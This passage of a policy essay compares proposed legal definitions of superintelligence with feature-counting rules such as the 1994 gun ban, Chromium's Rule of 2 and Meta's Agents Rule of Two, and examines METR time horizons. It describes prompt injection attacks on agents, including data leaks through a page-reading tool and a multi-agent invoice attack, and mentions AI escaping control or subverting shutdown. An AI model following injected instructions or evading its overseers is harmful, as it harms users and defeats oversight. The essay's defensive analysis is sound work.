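Schlangen objects that the ban would outlaw AI already in use. His best evidence is that the sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but he points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a developer could not rely on having meant no harm.

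The trait of deceiving humans may cover even more systems. If the wording is as broad as Roll Call's description, a chatbot that can bluff at poker or write a convincing phishing email would seem to have it.

Roll Call reports that Casar responded to such worries by saying the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which depends on compute, but this doesn't answer an objection to the separate ban on traits. The sponsors give a better reply in their summary, where they explain that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A developer might therefore be able to keep its product by removing the banned trait, though removal methods are still fragile.

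Supporters can also argue that the bill's reach is deliberate. The sponsors cited what current models can do as a reason to act, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But the bill goes beyond the target Casar has described, which is AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off, as quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The ban on traits would cover a hacking agent with a working off switch, even though such an agent doesn't fit that description.

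Some supporters of regulation also think the proposal is too broad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written when the sponsors announced their plan, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That would cut the list to one trait, but Congress would still have to define it. According to Reason, S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

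### Autonomy as part of each skill

The UK bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to subvert or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Nobody can safely test whether a system can do this, which is presumably why the draft also relies on warning signs.

ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Any one of them is enough, but the system must be able to exercise it "independently", so each item requires both skill and autonomy. A system still counts as acting independently if a person's involvement is nominal, is "limited to providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system", or otherwise falls short of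 meaningful control over the important steps.

This wording could cover a chatbot that acts only when someone types, even though it has almost no autonomy when measured by how long it works unattended. If a person does the physical work of making a pathogen by following the chatbot's expert instructions, that work may be no more than "execution at the direction of the system" under the UK test. The chatbot would then have the skill independently. This definition might cover an expert virology system without the special exception Aguirre needed. The developer would reply that the user chose the goal and could have stopped at any step.

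The bill also focuses more on changes in a model's skills than on their level. It would ban work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, meaning an increase that a qualified evaluator would consider meaningful. This avoids part of the objection to S. 5493, because a company could keep running a model that already had the skill, as long as the model was not superintelligent. But a company that tried to make its next model better at breaking into computers would commit an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment, however weak the model was to begin with.

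The draft's other test of autonomy has a gap. The bill would ban work towards AI systems that carry out AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. Human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" doesn't count under the test for precursor skills, but the research test has no such exclusion. A manager who clicked "approve" at every stage without reading anything might therefore keep an almost fully automated laboratory outside the ban.

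### Factors instead of conditions

Annex XIII avoids this kind of argument by letting the Commission decide how to weigh the factors. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

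One factor, on benchmarks and evaluations, includes versions of all three of Aguirre's properties. Under it, the Commission must consider how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. None of these has a minimum, so the Commission could designate an expert model with very little autonomy. The provider can request a reassessment, but no earlier than six months after the decision. Because the annex supplements the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, providers of the largest models know their status without it, and the uncertainty falls mainly on providers of models below the threshold.

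### What "can easily be modified" adds

S. 2938 covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" its three characteristics, and Sanders and Casar used the same phrase in their summary. Like Aguirre's "can easily be made to", this wording stops developers from escaping the rule by leaving out the scaffold. It also means that a regulator can't rely only on testing the product as sold, because someone has to try modifying it and show that the modification was easy.

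S. 2938 does not specify who does the modifying, how long they may take or how much they may spend, though these details can determine whether a model counts as easy to modify. If a developer publishes a model's weights, any competent programmer can retrain it. If the developer only sells access over the internet, customers may be able to add tools and instructions but can't alter the weights. The same model could therefore be easy or hard to modify depending on how it is released.

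American federal law uses a similar phrase for guns, treating a weapon as a machine gun if it "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that this covered a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. In 2006 another appeals court set out factors for applying the phrase, such as time, expertise, equipment and expense. An AI statute could fix such limits from the start, for example by counting whatever a skilled engineer can achieve in two weeks with one percent of the model's original training compute. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but regulators could test against them, and so could developers before release.

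### Whether the law classifies a model or a system

Breadth and skill come largely from a model's training, but autonomy also depends on the software and permissions around the model. Nobody can apply a rule that requires all three to a model alone without assuming something about that software and those permissions. Suppose the same expert model can be used in a translation tool, a chat window and an agent that works for days. If the law classifies models, the company that trained the model has to comply because of what the agent can do, even if the company sells only the translation tool. If the law classifies systems, the rule covers only the agent, and the duties may fall on a customer who built the agent instead of the company that trained the model.

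*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many definitions do not clearly distinguish a model from a system. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

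S. 2938 combines models and systems by defining an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". Its definition of superintelligence concerns AI that "can enable a device or software" to act. A model without a scaffold might do this once someone else wrote the software. Annex XIII classifies models, but one of its factors is the tools a model can access, which would be part of the system under Sun and colleagues' definition.

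Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of their own system had led the model to produce it.

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures. The remedy changed the service, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model. A capability rule could fail in the same way if a developer complied by removing a tool from its product while the dangerous skill stayed in the model's weights.

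### The arithmetic of error

All of these definitions depend on tests that sometimes give the wrong result. If three independent tests are each right nine times in ten, a rule that requires all three capabilities covers only about 73 percent of the systems it targets. The table shows how often three forms of rule would cover each kind of system.

| Strong properties the system really has | "All three" rule | "At least two" rule | "Any one" rule |
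|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Two | 8.1% | 82.8% | 99.1% |
| One | 0.9% | 17.2% | 91.9% |
| None | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |

If each test detects its property 90 percent of the time, a legislature that wanted to restrict only systems with all three properties could catch 97 percent of them by restricting any system that tests positive for at least two. This rule would also restrict 83 percent of the systems with exactly two of the properties, such as passive expert chatbots. If the legislature instead required positive results on all three tests and wanted to catch 90 percent, each test would have to detect its property about 96.5 percent of the time. Adding a fourth required property would lower the share caught to 65.6 percent if all four tests detected their properties 90 percent of the time.

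These figures assume that errors on the three tests are independent, which is doubtful when the same laboratory runs all three on the same scaffold. The "all three" rule catches 90 percent, the same as a single test, if the tests always miss the same systems, but only 70 percent if each test misses a different 10 percent.

A case in between is more realistic. Suppose that a common fault, such as a badly built scaffold, makes all three tests fail 5 percent of the time, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each test still misses 10 percent overall, but the "all three" rule now catches about 81 percent. The "any one" rule drops from 99.9 to 95 percent because the common fault makes all three tests fail at once. The overlapping conditions in S. 2938 would probably lead to shared errors too, since a mistake about breadth could affect two of them.

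Deliberate evasion can weaken an "all three" rule more than random error can, because a developer needs to fail only one test to escape the rule. The rule can never catch a larger share of its targets than its weakest test detects. If developers can hide autonomy in 80 percent of cases, the rule catches at most 20 percent of the systems it targets, even with perfect tests of breadth and skill. Under an "any one" rule, developers would have to hide all three properties, which is difficult for a company that advertises its product's skill.

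## Rules that count features: rifles, browsers and AI agents

From 1994 to 2004, the United States banned certain guns by counting their features. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has used a similar count since 2019 to decide which code to accept, and Meta proposed one for AI agents in 2025. Like Aguirre's tiers, these rules allow a product some of the listed features but treat it more strictly once it has too many. Only the gun ban has been thoroughly evaluated, and its features test did poorly.

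### The 1994 assault weapons ban

A semi-automatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and loads the next by itself. The 1994 law banned some of these guns by name, including the AR-15 rifle and the TEC-9 pistol. It also banned any other semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine (the removable container that holds the bullets) and had at least two of these features:

- a folding or telescoping stock
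- a pistol grip that sticks out below the firing mechanism
- a bayonet mount
- a flash hider, or a threaded barrel to attach one
- a grenade launcher

This test allowed a gun to have at most one of the five features, so it permitted six of the 32 possible combinations. Manufacturers redesigned their guns to comply. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), an evaluation for the Justice Department, describes several of the redesigns. Colt sold a version of the AR-15 without the flash hider, threaded barrel or bayonet mount. It kept the pistol grip, which was legal as the only listed feature, and was otherwise essentially the same rifle. The maker of the TEC-9 removed the threaded barrel and the shroud around it and named the new pistol the AB-10, for "after ban".

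The law also covered "copies or duplicates" of the guns it named, but officials applied this mainly to exact copies. An earlier draft would have banned "substantial substitutes" too. Legislators dropped that phrase to win wider support for the bill, so near-copies stayed legal.

### What the evaluation found

Koper and colleagues found that after the ban took effect, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17 to 72 percent in the six cities they studied. Most of the decline came from assault pistols. The researchers found no clear decline for assault rifles, though crimes with these rifles were rare and the legal near-copies made the trend hard to interpret.

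According to most studies, assault weapons were involved in only about 2 percent of gun crimes before the ban. Guns with magazines holding more than ten rounds were involved in 14 to 26 percent. A separate part of the same law set a single threshold by banning those magazines, whatever gun they fitted. A large magazine lets a shooter fire many shots without reloading, which makes it arguably the most functionally important feature of most assault weapons, according to the evaluation. The listed features, by contrast, had "little to do with the weapons' operation".

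The magazine rule had a different weakness. It exempted magazines made before the ban, of which Americans had at least 25 million, and dealers imported 4.7 million more between 1995 and 2000. In the four cities with data, criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s, which offset the fall in their use of assault weapons. Koper and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent drop in gun violence. They expected the effects of renewing it to be "small at best" and perhaps too small to measure. Congress let the ban expire in September 2004.

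Because the ban exempted older guns and magazines, it is hard to say how much of this disappointing result the features test caused. The redesigned guns are more direct evidence against the test, because they kept almost everything that made the originals dangerous. Opponents of the ban similarly called the listed features largely cosmetic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. Supporters replied that a pistol grip helps a shooter control a rifle during rapid fire. If they were right, the law allowed a rifle to have the most dangerous feature on the list as long as it had none of the others.

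### From two features to one

Some states responded by lowering the number of features needed to ban a rifle. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a rifle that was legal under the state's two-feature test. Connecticut and New York both switched to a one-feature test the following year. California had used one since 2000.

A one-feature test allows only one of the 32 combinations, the rifle with none of the features. Manufacturers made that one too, selling "featureless" rifles in California, some with a fin on the grip that kept the shooter's thumb from wrapping around it. Others kept the features and changed the magazine. The test applied only to rifles with detachable magazines, and the state's regulations did not count a magazine as detachable if removing it required a tool. So they fitted a small recessed button that released the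 magazine when the owner pressed it with the tip of a bullet. California closed this gap in 2016.

Federal import rules went through a similar change earlier. From 1989, officials refused to admit foreign semi-automatic rifles that had any of a list of military features. Importers then brought in copies of the AK-47 that had no pistol grip, flash hider or bayonet mount but still took its large magazines. In 1998 the government expanded the list to include the ability to take such magazines, which stopped imports of another 58 models. Allowing fewer features had not been enough while the list left out the most important one.

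### Chromium's Rule of 2

A web browser constantly handles data from strangers, some of it malicious. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to have at most two of three properties. Chromium's developers added the rule to their security guidelines in 2019, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Chromium Docs* (2025).

The first property is untrustworthy input, which includes almost anything that arrives from the internet. The second is an unsafe programming language, such as C or C++, in which a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. An attacker who finds such a mistake can send data that makes the program run the attacker's own instructions. The third is high privilege, meaning the program has permission to do a lot on the computer, such as opening all the user's files.

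The attack needs malicious data, a memory mistake for that data to exploit, and enough privilege to do serious damage afterwards. Removing any one of these prevents the attack or limits its effects:

| Property removed | What programmers do | Why the other two are tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Accept only data that provably comes from a trusted company | An attacker can't supply the data |
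| Unsafe language | Write the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust | The data finds no memory mistake to exploit |
| High privilege | Run the code in a sandbox | The attacker gains control of very little |

Chromium reports that, as of March 2019, memory corruption was the obvious cause of all but about 5 of its 130 publicly listed critical bugs. Roughly 96 percent of the bugs therefore required an unsafe language, and the rule could not have prevented the rest by changing the language.

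The Chrome security team enforces the rule by reviewing code before it is added to the browser, and it generally refuses any change that combines all three properties. A reviewer can see which language the code uses, where its data comes from and which part of the browser runs it. Some Android functions appear to be written in Java, a safe language, but pass the work to C++ code, so the team counts them as unsafe. The officials who enforced the gun ban had no comparable power to treat a renamed and slightly altered AR-15 as an AR-15.

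The rule has exceptions. Chromium allows RE2, a library that searches text for patterns, to handle hostile input because its developers have spent years testing it against such input. Some older code also breaks the rule, including the part of the browser that handles network traffic on Windows. The security team prioritizes preventing new violations and removes old ones over time. A regulator could treat AI products already on the market the same way, though old violations stay dangerous until they are fixed.

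### The lethal trifecta

AI agents have a similar weakness. A language model processes its instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish which parts come from its user. If an agent reads an email or a web page that contains instructions, it may follow them. Willison named this attack prompt injection in 2022.

In June 2025, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* identified three properties that together let an attacker use prompt injection to steal data. The agent has access to private data, it reads content an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. An assistant that manages someone's email has all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can send a message to it, and the assistant can send replies.

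Willison argued that the only safe course for users is to avoid the combination. Companies sell filters that supposedly catch 95 percent of such attacks, but an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, supports his argument. It tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt their methods. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original reports on most of them had shown almost no successful attacks. Access is easier to control than a model's judgement, since an agent with no connection to private data can't leak it even if an attacker fools the model.

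### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines the trifecta with Chromium's rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session, meaning one continuous run with a single working memory:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

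The last two properties are broader than Willison's versions. His trifecta covers only data theft, but an attacker might also want an agent to delete files or make a payment. Meta therefore put an "or" in both, which widens the rule without reducing the number of conditions.

Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each permitted pair:

| Property restricted | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | A coding agent that changes a company's live systems | It reads only material from approved authors |
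| Sensitive access | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms anywhere on the web | Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins |
| Power to act or communicate | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | A person confirms every booking and payment, and the agent opens only links from trusted sources |

An agent can also switch which two properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could research a question on the open web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and should need approval for its actions from a person or some other reliable check.

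### Are all the pairs safe?

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for covering more than data theft but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair "safe". An agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive-access property covers any system that matters to the user's security, not only private ones. An agent without sensitive access can change things, but only where the changes do little damage, such as in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

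Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on the word "sensitive". If an agent without sensitive access did serious damage, Meta could say that the system it damaged must have been sensitive. The developer needs to know beforehand which systems count as sensitive, and so would a regulator. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions and notes that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

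### The rule in 2026

OpenAI applied the same idea in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026. The mode restricts outgoing network requests, so an attacker who fools the model has more trouble getting data out. Willison welcomed it because it removes one part of the trifecta with fixed rules that don't rely on an AI's judgement. But the mode is optional, and most users keep the riskier combination. OpenAI's head of security said it wasn't meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful.

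Removing a property can also be harder than it looks, and a developer may mistakenly believe that an agent can't communicate externally. In July 2026 a researcher showed that Claude could leak private details through a tool meant for reading web pages, because the choice of which page to open can convey information. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability.

Human approval as a fallback has done badly in at least one test. Anthropic paid 1,053 developers to work with its coding agent and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic reports that its "auto mode", which checks the agent's actions automatically, would have blocked 89 percent of these commands. The company had a commercial interest in the comparison because it was making auto mode the default for most plans, but Willison found it plausible that people stop paying attention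 when they must approve every few steps.

Meta intended its rule to last only until prompt injection had a reliable remedy, so the rule would no longer be needed if automatic checks became good enough. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode against 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models, a much better result than earlier defences achieved. However, repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent evidence. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a clean result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

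Several research designs from 2026 use an agent's permissions to restrict these combinations. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a filter that removes an agent's permission to communicate externally whenever the agent's other permissions would complete the trifecta. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that administrators can already control each of the three properties separately on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers. *Bounded Agents* bans particular combinations of actions within a session. In its tests, no data-stealing attack succeeded with the full list of banned combinations, but 39.9 percent did when the researchers removed a single pair.

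### When a team breaks the rule

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) shows that a team of agents can break the Rule of Two even if each agent obeys it. Alhindi built five agents to process a company's invoices. One read email from suppliers but couldn't see private records or make changes. The others could see private data and make changes but didn't read email. Each had at most two of the properties, but they passed text to one another, so an outsider's instructions could travel from the first agent to the rest. In 40 runs with a malicious email, the team changed a supplier's bank details seven times.

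Alhindi proposes checking the whole team before it runs. His method maps which agents can pass text to which others. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change things. To fix the invoice team, he replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts four items, including the invoice number and the total, and discards the rest. In 40 further runs, no agent received any part of the attacker's instructions.

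The repaired system still handles email from strangers, private records and payments, so counting the whole system's properties would still give three. The repair changed the path between them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that a company trace how untrusted content could lead to a harmful action, then identify an independent barrier that would stop it. This is more accurate than counting, but it takes more work and the result depends on the skill of the person doing it.

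### Is each feature necessary to the harm?

A bayonet mount contributes almost nothing to a shooting, so a manufacturer can remove it and sell just as deadly a gun. Access to private data is different, because nobody can use an agent to steal private data it can't access. A combination rule works best when each listed property is necessary to the harm, because a developer can then escape the rule only by removing something the harm requires.

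Autonomy, breadth and skill do not all pass this test, and the answer changes with the harm:

| Harm | Autonomy | Breadth | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious person gets expert help with a biological weapon | Not necessary | Not necessary | Necessary, in biology |
| An AI system carries out a large cyberattack by itself | Necessary | Not necessary | Necessary, in hacking |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control | Necessary | Partly necessary | Necessary, in whatever escape requires |
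| One AI system replaces people in most intellectual work | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |

A developer could remove a system's autonomy without reducing the biological danger, much as Colt removed the bayonet mount from its rifle. Expertise in biology is more like a large magazine, which was dangerous in any gun that could take it. The 1994 law covered magazines in a separate rule, and Aguirre's exception for virology treats dangerous expertise in a similar way.

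The combination fits loss of control better. A system that only answers questions can't easily escape, and neither can an incompetent agent. The case for requiring breadth is weaker. To escape, an agent might need to break into computers, obtain money and deceive people. That is a wider range of abilities than a chess program has, but far narrower than the "most domains or tasks" in the American bills. A rule that required that much breadth could exempt an agent with all the abilities it needed to escape.

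Even a rule based on a necessary property offers little protection if a developer can escape it by reducing that property slightly. Meta's rule requires the developer to cut off access to private data or put it under effective control. Under a threshold for autonomy, the developer could shorten the time an agent works unattended to just below the limit, and the agent would remain almost as dangerous. That change would be more like removing a rifle's bayonet mount than cutting off access to data. Adding an approval button may not help much either, if most people approve even a clearly dangerous command.

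Developers' incentives also differ. A company that follows the Rule of Two protects its own users and data, so it has a reason to remove the property thoroughly. A company trying to avoid a stricter legal tier has the same incentive the rifle makers had, which is to keep as much of the original product as the law allows.

The harm that Aguirre emphasises most is a machine replacing people entirely. A single system would need all three properties to do this, but a company could instead connect a hundred narrow agents, each expert in one kind of work, and pass tasks between them. None of the agents would be broad, so a regulator who classified them separately would put none in the strictest tier.

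## How autonomy, breadth and skill are measured

A company can avoid the strictest tier if just one of its system's scores falls below the threshold, so the way regulators measure each property can determine which rules apply. Compute has an agreed unit, the FLOP, but researchers have proposed scales with different units for autonomy, breadth and skill. Two scales for the same property can also give different results for the same system.

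### What a system can do alone and what it may do alone

AI agents differ in both their ability to finish long work without help and their permission to do so, and an agent can have the ability without the permission. The ability comes mostly from the agent's model and scaffold, while the permission comes from settings that a developer or customer can change in a minute.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The levels measure how much an agent is permitted to do on its own, which the paper treats as a design choice separate from how capable the agent is.

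| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for risky actions or when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only stop the agent |

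A regulator can often read an agent's autonomy level from the product's settings and documentation, but the level doesn't measure how well the agent works. An incompetent agent that never asks for help is at level 5, well above an excellent agent that asks before every step. Feng and colleagues also suggest a test that combines autonomy and ability, in which testers find the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set accuracy on a benchmark.

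*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* adapts the six-level scale for automated driving, which runs from a car that a person drives entirely to one that can drive itself anywhere. At the lowest level of the adapted scale, an AI system can act only as its principal (the person or organisation it works for) dictates. One of the paper's "agentic profiles" describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its tools as a single system, so the same model without tools would need a new profile. The levels are verbal descriptions, so two inspectors could place the same agent at different levels, and the paper acknowledges that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy.

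### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent.

METR begins with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no reliable times for a task, it may use an expert's estimate. METR then puts the AI model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the resulting agent several times on each task in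 the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the agent's probability of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the results, and gives a task less weight if the set contains many similar tasks.

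A "twelve-hour" agent can be unreliable on much shorter tasks and still complete some much longer ones. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in early 2026. The agent should then complete a three-hour task about 70 percent of the time and a 48-hour task about 30 percent of the time. It should reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

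The 50 percent chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest horizons and their errors

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but it had already passed that by November. That month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's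 Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The intervals below come from Cotra and from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | METR's result published | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
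| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | |

The intervals are wide mainly because METR had few long tasks. The set METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more. Only five took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. The November update added longer ones.

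In March, METR (2026) examined other sources of error, using Opus 4.6 as the main example. About 15 percent of the tasks were public, and leaving them out cut the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows only how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

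Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a model can get a lower score by performing better. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. If it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve would have been steeper and its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Whoever writes the scoring rules should be aware of this, since a developer near a legal threshold might notice it.

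The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

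If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. A legislature could therefore predict fairly well when leading models will pass a line at, say, 100 hours. A licensing authority would have to decide whether a particular model has passed it, which is much harder.

### Where a line on autonomy could sit

METR describes a time horizon as a measure of difficulty. Despite its name, it is not the length of time that an AI can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The score also does not distinguish weak autonomy from weak skill. An agent may fail an eight-hour task because it loses track of its plan or because it doesn't understand cryptography.

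Some highly autonomous systems would also have short time horizons. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A customer-service agent could answer short questions unsupervised for a month and still have a time horizon of a few minutes. If a law used the time horizon to measure autonomy and a comparison with experts to measure skill, its two conditions would overlap, much as those in S. 2938 do.

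A measure of ability, such as the time horizon, suits a law that classifies models, since testers can put every model in a similar scaffold. The user's role depends on how a company has set up its product, so it fits better in a law that classifies systems. A law could use both, basing the developer's duties before release on the time horizon and the later duties of the company running the agent on the user's role.

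Any time-horizon threshold also has to avoid the ranges where the scale works badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. With a threshold of ten minutes, a trivial improvement could change a model's legal status. A threshold of eight hours avoids that range, but METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026.

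The law must state a success rate as well as a task length. For a hacking agent, succeeding half the time may be dangerous enough, because the attacker can try again, but a company wouldn't let an agent run its payroll unsupervised at that rate. METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99 percent success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and the result would be more sensitive to a few faulty tasks.

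### Scoring breadth across ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score out of 100 for how closely an AI matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides cognition into broad abilities and which psychologists use to design many human intelligence tests. The paper scores two of OpenAI's models on ten domains, each worth up to 10 points.

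| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's, yet it scored zero for storing long-term memories, meaning that it could not keep learning from experience. Because the domains are weighted equally, its full marks in mathematics offset this zero. Suppose one system scores 6 in all ten domains and another scores 10 in six domains and 0 in the other four. Both total 60, so a law that called any system with 60 points "broad" would treat them alike. But the second might be brilliant at writing and mathematics and unable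 to see, hear, react quickly or remember what happened yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia.

A legislature could instead require a minimum in every domain, but the rule would then cover only systems that met ten conditions instead of one. A developer could avoid it by selling its system without audio input, which is about as easy as taking the bayonet mount off a rifle. A safer rule might require the minimum in any seven of the ten, or only in the domains that matter for a particular harm.

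The position of the line matters as much as the weights. With the line at 50 points, GPT-5 would count as broad and GPT-4 would not, even though Aguirre lists GPT-4 as broad. The line would have to be at 27 or below to include GPT-4. The score and Aguirre's list differ partly because the score measures how well a system performs in each domain, so a chatbot with mediocre answers on every subject loses points for low skill. Aguirre also tests whether a system can perform tasks that its developers never trained it for. A fixed set of ten domains doesn't measure this well, since a developer can train for all ten.

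Testers would also have to decide whether abilities that depend on a scaffold count toward the score. Many current agents keep notes in files and read them the next day, which can look like long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a model's weakness in long-term memory. A regulator worried about what the agent can do might reasonably give the agent credit for memory anyway.

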